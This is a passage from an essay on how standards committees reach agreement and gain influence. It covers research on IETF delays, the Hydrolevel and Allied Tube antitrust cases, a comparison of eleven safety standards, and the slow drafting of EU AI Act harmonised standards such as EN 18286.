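Committees rarely have good evidence about which requirements will prevent the most accidents, so a standard's text can also depend on who attends, who writes the drafts and who can tolerate delay. Economists and sociologists have measured some of these influences, mostly in telecommunications and internet committees, which write compatibility standards that let one company's equipment work with another's.

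### Merit and influence

In 1990 Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu published a study of committees that had to choose between two rival technologies. Carl Cargill, who spent many years on computing standards, writes in *Why Standardization Efforts Fail* that they found a proposal did better when its sponsors submitted written technical contributions and understood the market. Firms that only attended meetings or offered ideas were usually much less successful.

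Written contributions probably matter because somebody has to supply the first text, which the other members then argue about. The chairman of the ASME boiler committee, for instance, brought the Massachusetts rules with him, and MISRA's rules for C may have begun as BT's.

Fiedler, Larrain and Prüfer (2023), in *Membership, governance, and lobbying in standard-setting organizations*, describe the 1990 result as a bias towards technologies that large, active firms support. They add that large firms may develop better technology, and they find the later evidence mixed. Bekkers and colleagues studied patents that firms declare essential, meaning that nobody can follow the standard without using them. A firm's involvement in writing the standard predicted these declarations better than the patent's technical merit did. But firms make the declarations themselves, so the measure partly reflects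 what active firms choose to claim. Rysman and Simcoe found that patents disclosed to four major standards bodies already had more citations than average patents, which suggests that the committees were choosing valuable technology. Both findings could be right if committees generally choose good designs but favour the more active firm when the merits are close.

### Why higher stakes slow a committee

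*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) examines how long committees take to agree. A working paper of the same title (Simcoe, 2010) sets out the theory and data in detail. Simcoe assumes that each member sponsors a design, that designs improve over time, and that everyone must accept a design before it becomes the standard. Some delay is therefore useful, because waiting may produce a better design.

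Suppose two firms, A and B, are choosing a connector. If neither gained anything from owning the winning design, waiting for a better one would be worth 10 to each, so they would accept any design worth at least 10 to both. Now suppose the winner gains an extra 4, perhaps because it avoids having to redesign its products. Each firm has an even chance of winning later, so waiting is now worth 12. If A proposed its own design, worth 10 to each firm before the extra gain, A would get 14 and B only 10, so B would refuse.

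A could win B over with a concession, such as a cheap patent licence. If B gains as much as A gives up, then A gives up 2, both firms end up with 12, and they agree without further delay. But the giver often loses more than the receiver gains. If half the value is lost, A must give up 4 to provide B with 2. That leaves A with 10, so A would rather wait too. The firms then settle only when somebody produces a better design, and the table shows how good it has to be.

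| Extra gain for the winner | Value of holding out | Design needed if concessions keep their full value | Design needed if concessions lose half their value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 10.7 |
| 8 | 14 | 10 | 11.3 |

As the winner's extra gain grows, the committee needs a better design before it can agree, so it takes longer. These invented figures keep the value of holding out fixed as the delay grows, but in Simcoe's model that value adjusts. A larger gain can also mean that members lose more by waiting, so he predicts longer delays only under certain conditions, such as when members are patient or the winner gains mainly at the others' expense.

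He tested the theory on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. Roughly half of its participants came from private companies in 1993, and more than 80 per cent by 2001. He collected 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups considered between 1993 and 2003. For each draft he calculated the share of organisations on the group's mailing list with commercial internet addresses, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

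A complicated subject or a slow chair can also delay a draft, so Simcoe needed a comparison group. The IETF publishes some documents without endorsing them, much like SAE's information reports. These IETF documents go through the same review as the endorsed standards, often in the same working group, but firms have less reason to fight over them. Simcoe measured how much more the commercial share slowed the endorsed standards than the unendorsed documents.

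The average standard took 774 days, and Simcoe estimated that each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days. The commercial share of the groups rose by about 30 points, which implies about eight more months for a typical standard. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when he compared documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3, with much more uncertainty, when he allowed for drafts that had switched tracks. One protocol went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before the IETF published it without endorsement.

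Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer than unendorsed documents. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade, because they usually work on only one or two standards and cannot offer a company a deal that covers several. This result is less certain, because the gap shrank to three months within working groups and could be due to chance.

There is good evidence from one organisation over one decade that commercial stakes caused delay, though they were far from the only cause. Simcoe's main statistical model accounts for 18 per cent of the variation in how long documents took. He does not claim that the delay did harm, since a slower committee may produce a better standard. Many firms evidently find standards bodies worth the trouble, since these bodies have continued to multiply and gain members (Ranganathan and colleagues, 2018).

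In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe treat a deadlock as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Waiting can be useful if the side with the better proposal holds out longer, but sometimes the members would do better to choose at random immediately. Farrell and Simcoe show that a neutral person with the power to break deadlocks can improve on both methods, even without knowing which proposal is better.

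### Leaders and allies

The IETF does not require a formal ballot. The chair of a working group decides whether it has reached "rough consensus", which usually means support from well over half of the active participants. Fleming and Waguespack (2007), in *Brokerage, Boundary Spanning, and Leadership in Open Innovation Communities*, followed careers at the IETF from 1986 to 2002 to see who became a leader. Strong technical contributions came first. After that, two kinds of position helped:

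- **Brokers** connect colleagues who do not otherwise work together. They were more likely to become leaders, but this depended heavily on attending meetings in person. Fleming and Waguespack think that colleagues are wary of people in this position and need to meet them before trusting them.
- **Boundary spanners** work in more than one technical area, such as security and routing. They were much more likely than brokers to become leaders, and going to meetings made no detectable difference to this.

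Peter Carstensen, who worked on medical device usability at the FDA, AAMI and the IEC at the same time, had connections of both kinds. The study does not cover what leaders did with their positions. It is also hard to tell whether attendance built trust or people who already expected to lead attended more often.

Outside alliances mattered in wireless standards. *Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) used data that followed firms over time in the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), the international body that sets mobile network standards. According to an earlier version of the paper, firms that also belonged to outside technical consortia contributed significantly more to new specifications. Once a firm was central to the committees, it could influence the outcome further through changes to the specifications. Firms that join consortia may care more about the standard,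 so membership may not fully explain the difference. Even so, a committee's membership list can miss alliances that its members have formed elsewhere.

Researchers are still trying to establish how much control companies have at the IETF. At a 2021 workshop held by the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the IETF's technical direction, many participants wanted to study this question. According to the IAB's report, they discussed tracking people's funding and changes of employer, because a participant's stated affiliation may not show who they work for. Perkins (2024), of the University of Glasgow, described a project that uses network analysis and language processing to study who develops the standards and whether the IETF's leaders listen to the wider community.

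Fiedler and colleagues model a committee in which some firms own patents, others make products that use them, and a certain share of the product makers must agree before a technology enters the standard. Up to a point, giving product makers more power lowers patent fees, expands the market and benefits consumers. Beyond that, patent owners stop contributing their best technology and the standard gets worse. The researchers did not test the model on data. They also warn that large product makers represent small ones poorly. Qualcomm, which earns much of its income from patents, funded their research centre's work on standards, though they say this did not affect the results.

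### How far the findings apply to safety standards

Every member in Simcoe's model wants a standard eventually, because equipment that cannot connect is worth less to everyone. In a dispute about safety, though, some members may be better off with no standard at all, so delay can become permanent. The employers who opposed the Z365 standard on strain injuries had no reason to accept any compromise the committee offered.

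A weak safety standard harms workers, patients or passengers, who seldom attend committee meetings, whereas the losers in a dispute over a connector standard are usually companies that could have joined the committee.

Once others have adopted a compatibility standard, firms follow it in their own interest, but a company can ignore a safety standard and still sell its product. Simcoe thinks his argument extends to certification schemes and codes of conduct, though he adds that conflicts there may lead to poor compliance, rival standards or a search for a friendlier committee, and that delay may matter less. For example, SAE published a 15-second rule for navigation systems, but the carmakers' own guidelines displaced it.

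*The Politics of International Standardization* (Bjørkholt, 2025) retells the history of shipping container standards from a book by Marc Levinson. An ISO committee settled on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, although the companies that had introduced containers used 24 and 35 feet and had to pay to convert. After a hard dispute over patents, the committee chose an American design for the corner fittings that cranes and lorries lock on to. It then realised that it had specified the fittings' shape but not the loads they must bear. Owners had to weld new fittings on to thousands of containers, which cost millions of dollars. The commercial dispute may have distracted the committee from the fittings' strength, though inexperience could also explain the mistake.

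Simcoe found that agreement takes longer when members have more to gain or lose, and this is probably true of safety standards too. The 7.8-day figure doesn't apply to them, because it depends on how the IETF works and what internet companies were competing over.

### One country, one voice

At ISO and the IEC, where the members are national bodies, countries compete as well as firms. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, two political scientists, argue in their book *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that the organisation of standards work at home determines who wins abroad. Their argument runs as follows:

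1. An international committee does much of its work early, when members agree on the scope and the first draft. A country that learns about a proposal late can only ask for changes to somebody else's text.
2. A national body needs an agreed position to influence the draft. If its own industries disagree in public, other countries can ignore it or side with one faction.
3. Germany and Britain each have a single main standards body, so information travels easily between domestic firms and the international committee. The United States has hundreds of competing organisations, and ANSI, which represents the country at ISO, has little power over them.
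4. European firms therefore tend to hear about proposals sooner and speak with one voice, even when American firms have equally good technology or a larger market.

Büthe and Mattli support this with surveys of companies in the United States and Europe. The surveys rely on managers' reports of their own influence, and managers who lost an argument may prefer to blame the system. A study from the American Institute for Contemporary German Studies (AICGS, 2011) likewise found that Germany often had the advantage in international standards, but that both the German and American systems had merits. It recommended that the United States become more involved in standards setting.

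The international success of AAMI's human factors process fits the argument about timing, because the committee had a text ready when the IEC needed one. But one committee and one well-placed official, Carstensen, achieved that success without any reform of the American system.

In a thesis that includes a new database on ISO's work, Bjørkholt also rejects the idea that ISO's committees are purely technical. She concludes that political, economic and strategic factors drive the process, and that countries can use standards to spread their own technology and depend less on others.

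### A letter about boiler controls

Lobbying within a committee becomes capture when a party gains control and uses it for private advantage. A famous American example involves the ASME boiler code. The facts below come from the Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982).

The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A smaller company, Hydrolevel, sold one with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

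John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay was acceptable. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as procedure required. Hardin drafted the answer without consulting the other members, which the rules allowed if he treated the matter as an unofficial communication.

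ASME sent the reply in April 1971 on its letterhead, signed by an employee. The letter warned that a time delay gave no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

Hydrolevel heard about the letter from a former customer and asked ASME for a correction. In June 1972 ASME replied that the code did not forbid time delays, but James had helped draft that reply too, and Hydrolevel still had trouble selling its device. Hydrolevel sued, and the defendants other than ASME settled before trial.

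The Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, although ASME had not approved the scheme and had nothing to gain from it. The majority reasoned that customers believed the letter because it came from ASME, so ASME had to answer for people who used its name. It also thought liability would encourage ASME to prevent such abuses, since nobody was better placed to do so. The dissenting justices worried about the burden on non-profit organisations that depend on volunteers.

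A delay in cutting off the fuel could be a real safety concern, depending on where the device is placed and how long the delay lasts. But customers could not tell whether they were reading the subcommittee's judgement or a competitor's sales argument.

### Two hundred and thirty new members

The second Supreme Court case, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), concerned a vote on the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many states and cities adopt as law with little change. In 1980 a company that made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, proposed that the code allow it. A technical panel agreed, and the proposal then needed a majority at the association's annual meeting.

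Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied signed up 155 of them, including staff from divisions that did not sell electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, or over $430 a vote. Group leaders at the meeting used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke about the proposal. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

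The plastic conduit company appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them. The company then sued. Allied relied on a legal doctrine that protects firms from antitrust liability when they lobby the government. It argued that trying to influence the code was much the same as lobbying, because governments adopt the code so routinely.

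The Court rejected this by seven votes to two. The association was a private body, and some of the people voting had a financial interest in the outcome. Allied was free to argue, with evidence, that plastic conduit was dangerous, but not to fill the meeting with voters who shared its commercial interest. The two dissenters feared that the threat of lawsuits would discourage companies from helping to write useful standards.

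### What the safeguards miss

Yates and Murphy, two historians of standards, trace consensus committees to engineering societies at the end of the nineteenth century. The societies developed the idea of balancing interests as firms became involved. ANSI's rules on balance, public comment and appeals continue this approach. Congress added a legal incentive with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, under which courts must weigh the benefits of a standards body's activities before ruling them unlawful, and a registered body does not face triple damages.

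The protection covers only organisations whose procedures include openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. NSS, which tested security software, sued a group that wrote standards for such tests. The Justice Department intervened in 2019, according to Contreras (2019), arguing that the court should not dismiss NSS's claims before establishing whether the group's procedures met these requirements.

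Antitrust law deters people. Cargill recalls a product manager whose business plan for a new consortium listed the members' market shares and described how working together could increase them. When the prospective members saw the plan, they all withdrew at once.

These safeguards would have only partly addressed the problems in the two Supreme Court cases. A balanced subcommittee would not have helped Hydrolevel, because Hardin wrote the answer alone. Publishing each interpretation and requiring several disinterested members to approve it would address that problem directly. Anyone who joined could vote on the electrical code, and the steel companies took advantage of that.

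Procedural rights can also help the stronger side. Industry groups used an appeal to stop the Z365 standard, even though unions had members on that committee.

Antitrust law also protects competition rather than safety. The plaintiffs in both Supreme Court cases were manufacturers who had lost sales. A worker injured because of a weak standard has not suffered a loss of competition, so would have great difficulty bringing the same kind of claim. If every manufacturer on a committee prefers a weak requirement, there may be no competitor with a reason to sue.

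Stakeholders differ most in whether they can afford to take part. Büthe (2010), in *Standards for Global Markets*, notes that non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented, although consumer groups, workers' representatives and environmental organisations may all count as stakeholders. According to an article in the Consortium Standards Bulletin (2019), people spend time and money on taking part when they expect a return. A manufacturer can set the cost against future sales, but a patients' group has many members who would each benefit a little, and few of them would pay an engineer to attend meetings for years.

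Delay increases this disadvantage. The average IETF standard took more than two years, and contested subjects took longer. In a long dispute, the side with less money may leave first even if its argument is better. Presence does not guarantee influence either. The Airline Pilots Association had one member on the DO-178B committee, which had about 270 people.

ANSI has a fund for consumer participants, and a 2012 European regulation lets the EU finance organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standards work. These organisations can comment on European drafts, but the national standards bodies vote on them.

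## Which features went with influence across the cases?

Committee members bargain over a document's text, but people outside the committee decide whether to use it. The table scores eleven documents on eight features of a group or its surroundings that might affect that decision. The first seven documents found users, while the last four had less success. Employers blocked Z365, carmakers' own guidelines displaced J2364, few people seem to have used IEEE 1228, and the workstation standard lapsed for nine years before its committee finished a new edition.

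A "narrow and reusable" document answers one question, and people can apply it to the next product without rewriting it. "Needed" means some organisation had to certify, insure, buy or police something and lacked a good text for doing so before the group published. "Kept current" means the group issued each new edition while the previous one was still in force. The medical row covers the process standards (HE74 and its international successor) but not the 500-page design handbook. "Unclear" means the evidence is thin or conflicting.

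| Document | Triggering accident | Narrow and reusable | Regulators took part | Earlier draft | Needed | Rival document | Strong commercial opposition | Kept current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J3016 driving levels | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Medical human factors | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DO-178 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
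| IEC 61508 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| MISRA C | No | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |
| GSN | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anaesthesia monitoring | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Z365 strain injuries | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| J2364 15-second rule | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
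| IEEE 1228 safety plans | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes | No | No |
| Workstation standard | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |

### Accidents, short documents and earlier drafts

Accidents clearly prompted only one of the seven successes, the anaesthesia standards. Most of the others began with engineers who found their terms confusing or their equipment hard to assess. The failures had no triggering accident either, so the lack of one cannot explain why they failed. An accident may still help a group overcome opposition. The boiler code, which is not in the table, followed a disaster and succeeded despite opposition from manufacturers. J2364 had almost no crash data to support it, and its opponents used that to argue against it.

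A short, focused text did not protect a group from opposition either. The first version of Z365 ran to more than 250 pages, and by the fourth draft the committee had cut it to 19, largely by moving material into appendices, according to ISHN's *Keeping up with ergonomics*. Relias Media's *Can ANSI succeed where OSHA failed?* contrasts the later draft, at 20 pages, with OSHA's 600-page rule. Employers still opposed the draft, even though it left out OSHA's most disputed provision, which required them to keep paying workers who were off with a strain injury. IEC 61508, by contrast, covered a system's whole life in several parts, and it spread through many industries.

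Five of the seven successes built on an earlier text, but so did J2364, which was not a success. Green reviewed five existing sets of guidelines for the subcommittee. A British one allowed no more than four glances of up to two seconds each, and a Japanese one banned searching for addresses while the vehicle was moving. Even with these to draw on, the subcommittee divided over its own limit. The Harvard anaesthetists had no earlier standard to build on and met no resistance.

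### Did it help to have regulators in the group?

Regulators helped write the medical process standard, DO-178 and IEC 61508, and now rely on all three. MISRA C, GSN and the Harvard monitoring standards also found users, apparently without a regulator in the drafting group, so having one does not seem to have been necessary for a standard to be adopted.

Government also had some part in at least three of the failures:

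- The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Factors Engineering of Computer Workstations* (2026), a draft of the next workstation standard, lists a committee member from the Department of Labor, OSHA's parent, and another from the FAA. The same list gives Compaq and Pacific Bell as employers, so much of it probably dates from earlier editions.
- ISHN counts government among the interests on Z365's 55-member committee, though it is unclear whether anyone came from OSHA.
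- A federal programme paid for J2364's background study. Louis Tijerina, who went on to lead NHTSA's critical test of the rule, was among those who commented on Green's draft.

Officials may also join a group after its document has become important. The list of 25 FAA members comes from the 1992 edition of DO-178. By then manufacturers and aviation authorities had treated the 1985 edition as their main guide to software for several years, so part of that attendance resulted from the document's influence. In the other two cases, the regulator's work came first. Carstensen was working on medical equipment standards at the FDA in the mid-1970s, before any AAMI guideline existed, and HSE issued its booklet on microprocessors four years before the IEC set up its task group.

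The FDA, the FAA and HSE all took part because they had devices, aircraft or factories to oversee and few criteria for judging the software or design. The standards may therefore have gained influence because someone needed them, rather than because regulators took part. GSN and the anaesthesia standards help to separate these explanations, since both spread with no regulator involved but with users who already needed them. A group with regulators but no such users would be equally informative, but none of the eleven cases clearly fits.

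Regulators who take part in writing a standard are probably more likely to rely on it later. They know what it says, and they have had a chance to remove whatever their agency could not accept. That would explain why the medical process standard, DO-178 and IEC 61508 all gained a formal or semi-formal place in regulation, while MISRA C spread mainly through companies and the firms that sell checking tools. But the workstation standard has no known official use, although its committee included government staff.

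### Was somebody waiting for the text?

Once a document is widely used, it is easy to find someone who needed it, so a fair test requires evidence of that need from before publication. Such evidence exists for six of the successes.

- **DO-178.** By the late 1970s regulators needed guidance that industry would accept, according to Aviation Today (2005), and RTCA told its first software committee to write something the FAA could use. This is a recollection from a quarter of a century later, but the FAA adopted the result in the year it came out.
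- **Medical human factors.** The FDA's design controls took effect before HE74 existed, and Carstensen said the agency asked the committee to hurry.
- **GSN.** The British defence standard that required a safety case for software dates from 1997, a year before Kelly's thesis set out the notation.
- **Anaesthesia.** Harvard's malpractice insurer was already asking how many accidents were preventable.
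- **J3016.** NHTSA wrote its own scale in 2013, which shows that it wanted one.
- **IEC 61508.** HSE's 1987 guidelines drew responses that showed a demand for a general standard. The IEC had begun work two years earlier, so this evidence is weaker.

It is unclear whether having a customer explains MISRA C's influence. Jones's remark that somebody paid MISRA to write a guideline suggests there was a customer, but the toolmakers who did most to spread the rules had their own reasons for doing so.

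Two of the failures, J2364 and IEEE 1228, had no evident user waiting for them. The IEEE 1228 and DO-178B cases are unusually similar, because both groups were American, dealt with dangerous software errors, and started in the autumn of 1989, with IEEE authorising its project on 9 November. RTCA's committee, which wrote DO-178B, had a formal request from the FAA, and it published 15 months before IEEE approved its standard. The two cases also differ in other ways, such as committee size, but the FAA's request is the difference that bears most directly on who would use the text.

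The Z365 case shows that the need for a standard can pass before the standard is finished. In the late 1980s OSHA was citing employers for strain injuries under their general duty to keep workplaces safe, and employers protested that they had no standard to follow. They might have welcomed one finished within two or three years. By 2001 OSHA had written its own rule and Congress had overturned it, so employers had little to gain from a voluntary standard and some reason to fear one. The people still waiting for Z365 had no power to make anyone else follow it. Bill Borwegen of the Service Employees International Union told Relias Media that the draft offered a blueprint to employers who wanted to do the right thing, and that the other employers were why an OSHA standard was needed.

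The workstation standard is the exception, and need does not explain why. Investigators in the early 1980s had no American standard for computer workstations, and people read the one that followed. The 1988 edition described only one posture, sitting upright, and Ergoweb's *Revised ANSI/HFES Computer Workstation Ergonomics Standard Nearly Ready for Review* (2002) says that some readers wrongly concluded it was the only correct one. So the text had some effect on how people thought about office work, and the society took 19 years to publish a corrected edition.

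A standard's influence also creates need for it. Once the FAA accepted DO-178, every avionics company had to know what the next edition would require. Evidence that need led to influence therefore has to come from before the first edition, and we can learn little from strong demand for a fifth edition about how the first one succeeded.

### Rivals, opponents and upkeep

Three of the four failures had rivals, but so did J3016 and GSN. Who owns the rival and what they would lose by dropping it seem to matter more than whether one exists. Public bodies dropped or adapted the scales that competed with J3016, but J2364's main rival belonged to the companies that would have had to obey the 15-second rule. By 2008 there were also two ISO test methods, which *Driver Interface/HMI Standards to Minimize Driver Distraction/Overload* (Green, 2008) compares with the SAE and carmakers' documents.

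The carmakers have maintained their guidelines. In December 2021 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), successor to the trade body that wrote them, amended them to let systems that monitor the driver's attention affect what content is available and when. Three months later the Alliance wrote to SAE praising J3016 as a "critical foundational document for the industry". The industry had embraced J3016 but supplanted J2364, another SAE document, which would have restricted what it could sell. On 30 September 2016 SAE raised J3016 to a recommended practice and cancelled the paper that explained the reasoning behind J2364, *Navigation and Route Guidance Function Accessibility While Driving Rationale* (2004).

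None of the seven successes clearly faced strong commercial opposition, though participants wrote much of the history of IEC 61508 and may have left some opposition out. Z365 faced such opposition at every stage. The Food Marketing Institute (2001), which represents food retailers and wholesalers, told the committee in March 2001 that the draft lacked sound science and did not reflect a consensus. After the committee adopted a draft, manufacturers and employers appealed through its internal procedure, according to EHS Today's *Industry Groups Appeal Draft Ergo Standard*. A later appeal to ANSI ended the project.

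However, opposition is partly a response to expected influence. Employers paid lawyers to fight Z365 because they thought a court or regulator might use it, while nobody fought IEEE 1228. A group that meets no resistance may have written a standard that people find acceptable, or one that nobody expects to matter.

The last column best separates the successes from the failures. All seven successes were kept up to date, compared with one of the four failures. But much of this upkeep is a result of influence, since users send in questions, buy copies and give volunteers' employers a reason to pay for their time. SAE revised J2364 in 2015 to little visible effect, so upkeep alone does not bring users.

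Maintaining a standard probably matters more for keeping influence than for gaining it. IEEE reaffirmed its standard in 2010 and authorised a revision in November 2019, but the standard became inactive in March 2021, before the revision was finished. The revision project, *Standard for Software Safety*, is still open.

### How long did it take?

| Document | Work began | First text of that edition | Official use |
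|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178 | May 1980 | January 1982 (20 months) | 1982, by the FAA |
| J3016 | 2011 | January 2014 (2 to 3 years) | September 2016 (32 months later) |
| HE74 | June 1998 | 2001 (about 3 years) | On the FDA's list by 2008 |
| IEC 61508 | 1985 | December 1998 (13 years) | Late 1990s, by HSE, on Ladkin's account |
| DO-178C | December 2004 | December 2011 (7 years) | September 2013, by EASA (21 months later) |
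| J2364 | About 1996 | Draft, January 2000 (nearly 4 years) | None known |
| IEEE 1228 | November 1989 | March 1994 (4 years 4 months) | None known |
| Workstation revision | 1988 | 2007 (19 years) | None known |
| Z365 | 1990 | Never approved (13 years) | None |

Drafting speed did not separate the successes from the failures. IEC 61508 and Z365 each took 13 years, while J3016 and J2364 took a few years each. IEC 61508 and Z365 differed in the demand for them when drafting ended. HSE was already using its own guidelines and was still enforcing the same law when the IEC finished. When Z365's committee finished, its country's legislature had just rejected a rule on the same subject.

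In every case where both dates are known, the text was in official use within three years. This took least time where the users had written the text. Harvard's anaesthesia department imposed its standards itself, and the FAA took up DO-178 within a year. Even a familiar document has to go through an agency's procedures. EASA set the terms for recognising DO-178C in July 2012 and completed the process 14 months later, according to its *Amendment 10 to AMC-20* (2013). Official use of J3016 took longer, perhaps because NHTSA had published its own scale only months before.

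Success can also slow a group down. DO-178 took 20 months and DO-178C took seven years, and the third edition of IEC 61508 will arrive about 17 years after the second. Companies have built their processes around these documents, so every change costs somebody money. J3016 has avoided this slowdown so far because it defines terms and sets no requirements that a car could fail.

The workstation committee was slow for other reasons. Its revised draft was due for public comment in March 2002, but the society did not publish the standard until 2007. In Ergoweb's *New ANSI/HFES Standard for Computer Workstations a Milestone*, Alan Hedge of Cornell University, who once chaired one of the committee's subcommittees, said "we were shooting at a moving target". Computers were changing faster than researchers could study how people used them, and where evidence was lacking the members had to agree on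 a best guess. Money may help with such problems. Green thought broadening J2364 would be especially slow without a paid consultant to do the background work.

### How much can eleven cases show?

Not much by way of statistics. Nine documents have a clear score for "needed", and three of those nine are failures. Two of the nine score "no", and both are failures. If somebody dealt out the two "no" scores at random, the chance that both would land on failures is

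3/9 × 2/8 = 1/12,

or about 8 per cent. With eight features to look through, the chance that at least one would look this good by luck is 1 − (11/12)⁸, or about half, if the features were independent and had similar scores. They are not independent, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it is a reason to treat the table as a source of hypotheses.

The choice of cases is also a problem. The successes were included because they are famous, and the failures because they left press reports and catalogue entries. Seven of the 32 scores for the failures are unclear, compared with six of 56 for the successes. A group that dissolved after two meetings would not appear. If most such groups also had a waiting user, that feature would no longer seem important.

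Anyone who scores the cases already knows how they ended, which makes it easier to see a user waiting for DO-178 than for IEEE 1228. Someone else could reasonably score several cells differently. Z365 might be a "yes" for need based on the 1980s, and so might J2364, since a federal programme paid for the research behind it. With both changes, three of the four failures would have the feature, and it would do little to distinguish failures from successes.

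The documents are also connected. The DO-178B committee checked its text against a 1991 IEC draft on software for industrial safety systems, and a union member, David LeGrande, served on both the workstation committee and Z365. An agency that needs a text also tends to send staff, bring an earlier draft and discourage rivals, and eleven cases are too few to show which of these features made a document influential. Finally, sorting the cases into successes and failures hides the difference between J3016, whose words governments use, and the anaesthesia standards, which changed what doctors did in the operating theatre.

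### What research on other standards adds

Studies that compare successful safety standards with failed ones are hard to find. The nearest useful work is on business standards. *Standardization Cycles* (Botzem and Dobusch, 2012) compares Microsoft Windows with the International Accounting Standards, which companies in more than 100 countries use for their financial reports. It draws on existing histories and on interviews with 26 managers of computer systems and seven people who set accounting standards.

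They argue that writing a standard and spreading it form a repeating cycle. A standard can earn acceptance because the people it affects helped to write it (input legitimacy) or because it solves a problem for its users (output legitimacy). Wide use strengthens output legitimacy, which brings more users and gives the standard's owner more freedom in writing the next version.

The accounting rules took more than 25 years to spread. A federation of national accountancy bodies wrote the early versions by combining different countries' rules, and these versions were too vague to satisfy national law or banks. The standard-setters later removed most of the alternatives the rules allowed and cut their decision-making body from more than 50 people to 14. Governments, stock exchanges and the World Bank then required companies or countries to use the rules.

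Much of this fits the safety cases. Outside organisations made voluntary accounting rules mandatory, just as the FAA, insurers and defence buyers did with technical documents. The workstation committee also had more than 50 members, and Hedge credited a small group of "dedicated editorial enthusiasts" with finally getting the standard out. But committee size cannot be the whole explanation, because about 270 people worked on DO-178B and finished in roughly three years. They divided the work among five groups and had an agency waiting for the result.

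Botzem and Dobusch argue that successful standards also need people to adapt them to local conditions. Independent software firms did this for Windows. SAE has a similar arrangement for J3016, which an interviewee in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) called "sort of the 'Constitution'" of driving automation. Other SAE groups write more detailed definitions for subjects such as system architecture and vehicle manoeuvres, and keep them consistent with J3016. The industry versions of IEC 61508 and the companion documents to DO-178C work similarly.

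The theory fits less well on participation. Both Microsoft and the accounting body involved fewer outsiders in the writing once their standards had spread. SAE did the opposite with J3016, bringing in ISO after governments had adopted its terms. One reason may be that American agencies must by law prefer texts from open consensus bodies, so a safety committee that excluded outsiders could lose the users it had gained.

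Both standards that Botzem and Dobusch studied came to dominate their fields, so the study cannot show which features separate success from failure, and they warn against generalising from it. Both standards also become more valuable as others adopt them. A company that uses common accounting rules gains when its competitors do the same, because investors can compare them. A hospital that monitors patients' oxygen gains almost nothing when another hospital does so too, so adoption of that kind of standard probably depends more on an insurer, buyer or regulator asking for it.

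## How far have AI safety groups come along the same path?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, and leaves the technical detail to standards. CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards organisations, assigned the job of writing them to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). Few committees have started with such certain demand for their work. Engineering societies, an ISO committee, associations of AI companies and a US government office have also published documents on AI safety, but most of these groups cannot name anyone who has to use what they wrote.

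### A law that waited for its committee

A company that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must assume it meets the matching legal requirement until they find otherwise. According to the European Commission, its officials compare a finished standard with the Act before publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The arrangement resembles the FDA's list of recognised standards, except that legislators had already set the deadline for companies to comply.

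In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC then made an exception to their procedure. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that did well in its public enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that a smaller group was to finish the most delayed drafts and several committee members thought the changes could undermine consensus.

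Their worry has some basis, because the exception let the committee answer objections after publication, whereas an ANSI committee must answer them before approving a text. The first standard still went to a formal vote, and the national bodies approved it, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

That standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, 41 months after the Commission's request. As a process standard, it specifies a quality management system (the procedures, responsibilities and records a company needs) but not how accurate or safe an AI system must be. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", a large claim for one document in a set that is mostly unfinished. Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for consultation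 that summer, but the drafts on bias and data quality had not reached that stage. In late October EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard under the Act.

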